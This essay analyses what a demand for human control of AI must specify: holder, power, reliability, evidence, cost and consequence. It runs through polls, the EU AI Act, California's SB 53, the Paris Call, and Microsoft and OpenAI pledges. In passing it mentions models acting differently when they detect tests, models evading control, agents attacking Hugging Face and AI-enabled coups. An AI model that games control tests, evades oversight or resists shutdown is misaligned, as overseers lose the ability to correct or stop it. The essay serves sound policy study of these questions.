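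Polls on a pause show a similar pattern. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of Bryson Gillette's respondents supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe. But 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, so at least 37% supported both. When Quinnipiac made people choose a year later, only 30% wanted to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The Bryson Gillette and Quinnipiac surveys were worded differently and opinions may have changed in between, so comparing them can't show exactly how many supporters of a pause would choose something else if they had to pick. Still, 77% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted either to stop or to slow down, far more agreement than Prothro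 and Grigg found on most of their applications.

Hardly any of these questions mention a downside of control. "Even if it slows down AI development" seems to describe one, but 64% of adults in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast, so they would see a slowdown as a benefit. The Fox News question came closer by mentioning China, and most voters still preferred a careful approach. People disagree more about who should be in charge. Balara reported little agreement on who should regulate AI, and Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, found that 39% of adults trusted neither political party to handle it well.

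The economist Charles Jones calculated what it might be worth paying in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* American policymakers value a life at about $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth

0.01 × $10 million = $100,000

per person, which is more than the country produces per person in a year. If the danger falls within the next two decades, Jones thinks that spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce it could be justified, depending partly on how well the spending works. No poll in the table asked whether people would pay anything like that.

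Jones's multiplication also needs both technical expertise and public judgement. Experts have to estimate the risk, and if they said 0.1% instead of 1%, the answer would fall from $100,000 to $10,000. The $10 million figure depends on how much people are willing to give up for safety, which AI researchers can't discover by studying a model.

### What specialists can check

Suppose a law required every AI company to show once a month that it can halt any of its models within 60 seconds. An inspector could check this with a stopwatch, customers could compare companies' times, and a court could fine a company that took ten minutes. If the law said only that humans must stay in control, the court would first have to decide what that meant. Specialists can notice things that ordinary observers would miss, such as whether a model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test.

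A measure tends to become less reliable once people have a reason to improve their score, which is known as Goodhart's law. Suppose a company needs to raise its model's score on a control test by 40 points. An hour of real safety work adds one point and an hour of practice on similar tests adds two, so the company can do either 40 hours of safety work or 20 hours of practice. If it chooses practice, the score rises by 40 points but the model is no easier to control.

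Even an honest company can follow a poor measure. The hospital whose purchasing manager approved all 300 of her daily orders would score perfectly on human approval. Thresholds for computing power have a related weakness. O'Sullivan notes that a 2023 American executive order, since revoked, put its strongest obligations on models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Regulators can measure computation fairly easily, but the danger comes from what a model can do, and a developer with more efficient methods can build a dangerous model below the threshold.

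Regulators can make tests harder to game by keeping some of them secret and replacing them often. They also need someone to keep asking whether a good score still means that people could stop the machine. A new member of a parliamentary committee might notice that it doesn't before a specialist who has spent years refining the test.

### Who gets to decide

O'Sullivan objects to the technocratic framing mainly on political grounds. When "alignment" became the central problem in AI, he argues, people took for granted that superhuman AI would exist and that the challenge was "technical rather than political". Executives who warned of extinction could then present themselves as the only people able to prevent it, and citizens were told that the subject was too difficult for them.

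He illustrates who holds power with the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023. The board tried to dismiss Altman over concerns about his candor. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them along with Altman, and within days he was back and board members who had opposed him were leaving. This is good evidence that a board may have formal authority over a company but much less power in practice. It is weaker evidence about technical language, because thresholds and equations didn't decide the dispute.

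O'Sullivan also argues that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from present harms, such as software that monitors warehouse workers and fires those who fall behind. The public seems able to worry about more than one AI risk at once. In Quinnipiac University's poll, 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm than about autonomous AI agents, while 33% were more concerned about the agents. O'Sullivan's criticism may apply better to governments, which have less attention to spare than the public does.

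Vague language can hide who holds power just as well as technical language can. If a law requires only that humans stay in control, without a published standard, the company that built a model will usually decide whether it complies. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so a vague law would leave the decision with people whom most of the public distrusts. If a published threshold is badly chosen, a journalist or a rival expert can at least explain what is wrong with it.

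O'Sullivan wants to keep specialists involved. He suggests that citizens' assemblies could have real authority over whether a city uses facial recognition, and that developers could be required to show a system is safe before deploying it. An assembly could decide how much safety to require, but it would need experts to judge whether a developer had demonstrated it.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

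The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is both broad scientific consensus on safety and control and strong public buy-in (announced in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). Neither scientists nor a public eager for new medicines could therefore end the prohibition alone. Meeting both conditions wouldn't oblige anyone to lift it, because the statement specifies only what has to happen first.

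The statement doesn't specify how broad a consensus has to be, which scientists count, or whether the public is that of one country or the whole world. These details could decide the outcome. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 30% of American adults said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Developers could obtain "strong public buy-in" without changing any of those minds if it means 60% support, but not if it means 75%.

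So the statement does postpone the definitions, but it would also stop development until people agree on them. That gives companies that want to build a reason to help define control, whereas a company that accepts only the bare demand for control can keep building while people argue about what it means. The same incentive doesn't apply to defining "superintelligence", because a company could keep building by claiming that its latest system isn't one, and the statement gives no test for this.

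Even supporters describe the proposal differently. A signatory writing in Asia Times insisted that it called for a global ban, not a temporary pause. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, which welcomed the statement as building on the Center's own from 2023, called it a "moratorium", which normally means a temporary halt. Both descriptions fit the text, because the halt would last until both conditions were met.

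Dean Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, objected at the time that such statements feel nice to sign but are too vague to become policy. That is a fair criticism of the statement as a draft law, but being vague helped it create common knowledge. The Center for AI Safety counted five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and major political figures from both left and right among the signatories, and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. A version with a computing threshold and a list of inspectors would probably have lost many of them. Researchers have since begun to describe how a prohibition could work in practice, which they can do without asking everybody to sign again.

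The condition about scientists raises a harder problem, because scientists usually come to agree about a technology by studying examples of it, and the prohibition would leave them none to study. They could study weaker systems, but what they learned might not carry over to a superintelligence. In that case, a prohibition that sounds conditional could turn out to be permanent.

Many signatories would accept that, since people who can't tell whether a machine is safe without building it have good reason not to build it. But if theory did advance far enough, somebody would have to announce that the scientists agreed and the public approved. The statement doesn't name anyone to do this, and a company with a finished design would be tempted to make the announcement itself.

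## What a demand for control must specify

The bare demand for control leaves out far more than the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence does. A complete demand would fit this template:

*Holder H keeps power P over system S, against failures F, with reliability R, shown by evidence E, at a cost of up to C, and with consequence X for falling short.*

"Advanced AI must be controlled" gives a rough idea of S and leaves the other seven blanks empty. A chief executive and a campaigner could both sign it with these demands in mind:

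| Blank | The chief executive's demand | The campaigner's demand |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | The company | An elected government |
| Power | To stop the model | To stop it, correct it or veto its release |
| System | Models on sale | Any model, including one still in training |
| Failures | Human extinction | Any serious harm to the public |
| Reliability | Usually works in tests | Fails less than once in a million times |
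| Evidence | The company's own report | Unannounced inspections |
| Cost | A week's delay | Never releasing the model |
| Consequence | A public explanation | Loss of the license to operate |

Two signatories could each cite the other's signature as support and would not discover their disagreement until somebody tried to write a law. If each of the eight blanks had just three serious answers, the sentence could express 3⁸ = 6,561 different demands.

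### What goes in the blanks

P can be the power to direct, correct or stop a system, and people who want one of these may not care about the others. People disagree more openly about the choice of system S. In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders called for strong public oversight of superintelligence but didn't want governments to require licenses or audits for anything less capable, according to AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI ‘Superintelligence’ is Like Nuclear Power*. Their reason, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*, was that similar standards for weaker technology would "water down the focus" on the dangerous kind. This position makes sense if the serious danger arrives only with superintelligence. It also lets a company support strict rules for systems that don't exist yet while keeping its current products exempt.

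People also fear different failures F. Chin and colleagues summarize work by Bales, who distinguishes three ways AI could disempower people. AI systems might exercise power over humans (domination), undermine people's ability to get what they want (incapacitation), or play the key role in deciding humanity's future (disenfranchisement). An off switch could help a great deal against domination. It would help much less against disenfranchisement, because the systems might be doing exactly what their owners asked.

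Reliability R and evidence E depend on each other. Suppose a law requires a shutdown procedure to work at least 99.9% of the time. An inspector who relied on tests alone would need about 3,000 successes in a row to be 95% confident of that, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. At one test a month, this would take 250 years, and even then the result would apply only to emergencies that resembled the tests. Companies don't agree on what evidence to collect. Chin and colleagues report that xAI measures tendencies such as deception and sycophancy, while the Korean company NAVER reviews its models periodically and whenever their performance improves greatly.

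Cost C and consequence X are also connected. If a company gains G by breaking a rule, and inspectors catch it with probability p, a fine removes the financial temptation only if

p × fine > G

If a company could earn an extra $50 million by skipping a safety test, with a one-in-four chance of getting caught, the fine would have to be more than $200 million to deter it. With a smaller fine, its managers might still run the test, but out of conscience or to protect its reputation rather than because of the fine.

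### Who holds control

Humanity can't collectively operate an AI's off switch, so in practice a company, a state, or some institution acting for the public will hold it.

Control is easiest to give to the company running the AI, because its staff already operate the machines, but they also profit from keeping them on. An early Microsoft policy document stated the bare demand that advanced AI must be controlled in almost those words, yet conceded that guardrails for AI "should not be left to technology companies alone". It can also be unclear which part of a company should hold control. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that OpenAI's nonprofit parent should keep control of the business, because the nonprofit's legal purpose is for AGI to benefit all of humanity, and this takes priority over building AGI. The letter quoted Sam Altman's 2017 statement that OpenAI wanted to be accountable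 only to "humanity as a whole". But humanity has no procedure for dismissing a chief executive. The nonprofit's board had one and used it to dismiss Altman in 2023, but he returned within days.

A state can compel companies to obey and punish them if they don't, but a demand for state control must specify which state. *Sam Altman issues call to arms* (Ma, 2024) reports that Altman, in a newspaper article that year, called control of AI the "urgent question of our time" and wanted "democratic AI" to prevail over "authoritarian AI". If he is right, tighter control is not always an improvement. A dictator's AI might respond to every correction and stop the moment he told it to, and that obedience would make it more dangerous.

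Human helpers sometimes refuse orders. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit balked at storming the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Obedient machines would have carried out the assault. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection, because a small group would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and officials to seize power. This danger applies to elected governments and companies as well as dictators. Someone who asks only for firm human control of AI would have to count such a coup as a success.

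Altman has raised a version of this worry. In August he warned against a future in which a handful of companies or people control AI and nobody else has a say, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears* (2026). "The right approach is for people to deeply control the future," he said. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* likewise opposes concentrating power "among a few companies, governments, or individuals", and calls for powerful systems to be "subject to human control". These aims can conflict. The more people who have their own powerful AI, the harder it is to make sure that all of them keep it under control. Restricting it to a few makes the AI easier to supervise, but makes it harder for everyone else to supervise those few.

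Public control would avoid some of these problems, but nobody knows how to arrange it. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders wanted people around the world to "democratically decide" on the limits and default behavior of AI systems. AI Business reported that they didn't yet know how to design a mechanism for this, though Greg Brockman, the company's president, was looking to Wikipedia for inspiration. Three and a half years later, he and Altman were still leaving society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but proposed no way for it to do so.

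One partial answer is to give different powers to different holders. Suppose five officials oversee a military AI system. Each has a 2% chance of wanting to misuse it and a 90% chance of being reachable in an emergency, and these chances are independent.

| Officials who must act together | Chance that enough of them want to give a harmful order | Chance that too few are reachable to stop the system |
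|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 9.6% | 0.001% |
| Any three of the five | 0.008% | 0.9% |

Requiring three officials to approve an order makes misuse about 1,200 times less likely, but requiring three to stop the system makes it much more likely that nobody can. So it should take several people to direct the system and only one to halt it. A single official could then halt it for a bad reason, which is usually tolerable but would be serious at the hospital whose deliveries all depended on its purchasing agent. Requiring three approvals would also protect much less against misuse if one president appointed all five officials for their loyalty, because their intentions would no longer be independent.

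### Laws and declarations

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is more specific than most demands for control. It requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, so that people can "effectively" oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". A related article requires the organization using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

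The rules are fairly clear about who holds control, what power they have and over which system, and a company that breaks them risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. They are vaguer about how reliable that control must be. They set no numerical standard for "effectively", overseers need these powers only "as appropriate and proportionate", and in most cases the company that built the system also assesses whether it complies. Overseers must be able to remain aware that they may trust the machine too much, but an experiment in which trained doctors followed planted errors suggests that this may not be enough.

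Article 14 also covers less than the phrase "high-risk" suggests, because the Act lists particular uses. Ordering saline for a hospital probably isn't one of them, and a laboratory testing a far more capable model on its own computers wouldn't have to comply with the article. The article also doesn't bind anyone yet. The EU postponed its start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

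The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers the most capable models themselves, defines the risk of loss of control as one of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This specifies the powers involved in control better than most texts do, but "humans" doesn't specify which people should hold them.

The word "reliably" has no numerical threshold either. Companies that sign the code set their own levels of acceptable risk, justify them to the EU's AI Office, and promise not to go ahead with a model whose risks they find unacceptable. Keeping that promise could mean abandoning a model, but the company makes the first judgment about whether it has to. Signing is voluntary, but the legal duties behind the code are binding, and breaking them can lead to fines on the same scale as those for Article 14.

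California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, specifies failures precisely. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. One way this could happen is through a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and follow it.

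SB 53 doesn't define "control" or require a developer to be able to stop anything. A developer must report "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for failing to report, misleading the public or breaking its own framework. A company could therefore lose control of a model, report the deaths on time and comply with the law, as long as its framework didn't promise more. The penalty would do little to deter the imaginary company that stood to gain $50 million. A fine of 3% of annual turnover would be large enough if that company's turnover were more than about $6.7 billion.

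Governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies. The list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has nine countries and nine companies. It adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits Sakana AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

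The declaration's most concrete promise is that developers will have "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control". It extends to models that are still in training or used only by the developer's own staff, so it covers more than Mustafa Suleyman's narrowed pledge, which was only about release. If "within their control" refers to operations on the developer's own computers, the promise is substantive, although it excludes copies that other people have downloaded. But the phrase could also mean operations that the developer can in fact control. The promise would then be close to a tautology, and it wouldn't cover a model that had escaped.

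The promise on outside testing is weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that considered outside testing inappropriate could refuse it without breaking its word. The declaration also promises "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have established or recognized, so a company in a country without such standards has little to comply with. The declaration sets no deadlines or shared limits on risk, and Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks enforcement power.

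### What companies have promised

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September 2026. Its overriding objective is that humans keep meaningful control over AI, according to *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026). The draft ranks human control above finishing a task, so a model that can't finish a task within the rules must fail at it. *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (Reuters, 2026) adds that models must never resist correction or shutdown, and must treat any violation of the code as a failure.

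This specifies what must be given up for control, which most texts leave out. If the hospital's purchasing agent could meet its savings target only by evading the manager's approval, it would have to miss the target, and the hospital would pay more for its supplies. "Never" is also a clear standard of reliability, though probably unattainable.

Who holds control is less clear. The draft forbids models to help with chemical or biological weapons or to carry out offensive cyber operations, so "human control" can't mean that a model obeys whoever is using it. The objective alone doesn't determine who prevails if Microsoft, its customer and a regulator want different things.

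The draft code also puts the consequence on the wrong party, because a model that breaks it has failed but Microsoft faces no consequence. A separate document, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), covers the company's own decisions and lists loss of control among its capability thresholds. The draft code doesn't yet bind even the models. Woollacott reports that Microsoft planned to revise it after a public consultation and use the new version to guide development from 2027.

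OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This is one of the few numbers in any of these texts, and an inspector could check it. A complete standard would also specify how often the system must meet the time limit and who besides OpenAI can give the order.

Whether 35 seconds is fast enough depends on the failure. It would be more than enough for a model that was slowly drifting away from its instructions. But Reuters reported that roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July. If each took one action a second, they would take 24,500 actions in 35 seconds. The 35 seconds also don't include any time before somebody gives the order, and stopping a model's output doesn't undo what it has already done.

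Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the most ambitious of the company texts, on 30 November 2026. Its two principles, which Downes (2026) quotes in a piece of the same title, are that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and that passing each threshold should require "demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. They thought every leading laboratory should be willing to commit to this. At least in writing, then, they accept a very large sacrifice to keep humans in control.

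Their suggested measure is perplexity, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". It measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ to the n words that actually came next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gave one word a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of (1/16)^(−1/2) = 4. It would have had the same perplexity if it had spread its probability evenly over four words each time. Lower perplexity is better.

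Perplexity is exact and easy to calculate, as long as everyone uses the same text. It's less useful for a limit "relative to people", because language models have for years been better than people at predicting the next word, including models that could do few human jobs. A laboratory might also give a model dangerous abilities through later training that left its perplexity unchanged or made it worse. Altman and Brockman suggest that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is closer to what matters. But as Constantin points out, they don't specify where that threshold should be, who would check that laboratories respected it, or what would happen to one that didn't.

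Downes called the proposal a fancy way of "saying there are no limits". That is about right if each laboratory can decide for itself that its safeguards are sufficient, but too harsh if someone independent has to approve each increase, since a limit that rises only on good evidence is still a limit. Altman also said that the limits can rise "as human capabilities grow" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). This creates another loophole, because if human capabilities include what people can do with AI's help, every better model raises the limit for the next one.

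Amodei made narrower commitments on Anthropic's behalf the same day. According to Landymore, the company was delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. Anyone with access to the company's records could check whether it kept these promises. The 14-day wait will protect people only if somebody uses it to look for problems and can extend it after finding one.

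### Which blanks each text fills

| Text | H | P | S | F | R | E | C | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| EU code of practice | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| California's SB 53 | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Paris Call | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
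| Microsoft's draft code | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's halt procedure | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Altman and Brockman's proposal | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes | No |

Some of these judgments are debatable, but the last two columns show that only the EU code goes some way toward both specifying what a company must give up for control and penalizing it for refusing. The laws set penalties without specifying how much a company must give up. Under Microsoft's draft and Altman and Brockman's proposal, companies would give something up, but nobody would penalize them for refusing.

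A fully specified demand might require that a national regulator be able to halt any model that could kill more than 50 people. The halt would have to take less than a minute in 999 out of 1,000 unannounced tests. Developers would have to meet this standard even if doing so delayed a product by a year, and would lose their license if they failed. This demand is not a platitude, because people could disagree with it. Altman might object to the license requirement, a civil libertarian to the regulator's power, and an engineer to the one-minute limit.

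### When a precise rule fixes the wrong thing

The engineer might be right. A minute could be far too long for a cyberattack and needlessly short for a model that designs drugs. A developer who had to meet the standard might also spend money shaving off seconds when that money would do more good elsewhere. Vague words like "effective" at least let a court or an inspector consider what went wrong.

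This objection holds when the number is a proxy for something else, the technology is changing quickly, and the rule is hard to revise. Thresholds for computing power meet the first two conditions, because developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation. SB 53 partly avoids the third by requiring a state agency to review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes, though these take effect only if the legislature acts.

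The objection is much weaker against specifying the holder or the consequence. A rule that names the official who can order a shutdown doesn't become obsolete when a better model comes out, and neither does a license that the developer can lose. Lawmakers can write these into a statute and leave the number of seconds to a standard that specialists update. A company that opposes all precision because technical thresholds go out of date is using a good argument about R to leave H and X unspecified.

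### When vagueness helps

Diplomats often leave part of a demand unspecified on purpose, because specifying it would drive somebody away. The Paris Call may be an example. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that two months before the Paris Call, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and possibly an international oversight body. The Paris Call softened this to testing "where appropriate", and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it. We don't know whether they would have refused a stricter text. Only nine governments signed, so even if the vagueness attracted the companies, it didn't bring in more governments.

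The best precedent for starting with a vague agreement is the Vienna Convention of 1985, on protecting the ozone layer. It obliged countries to take "appropriate measures", using the same weak word as the Paris Call, and set no limits on any chemical. It led to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, one of the most successful environmental treaties, which required countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They later agreed to phase out these chemicals altogether.

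But the diplomats in Vienna had also passed a resolution asking the UN Environment Programme to organize negotiations on a protocol, if possible by 1987. They knew what was still unspecified, who had to convene the talks to settle it, and roughly when. The problem was also easier, because a small number of companies made most of the chemicals and substitutes were on the way. Talks on autonomous weapons started with a phrase that was similarly easy to agree on, "meaningful human control", and more than a decade later countries still disagree about which weapons it forbids.

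Vagueness therefore helps when signing commits people to a process that will make the terms specific. It does harm when signing satisfies the public and removes the pressure to continue, or when each signatory acts on its own interpretation. The Paris Call commits its signatories to establishing a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, which is the right kind of promise. But it sets no date for the framework and names no body responsible for producing it, so the signatories could put it off indefinitely without breaking their word.
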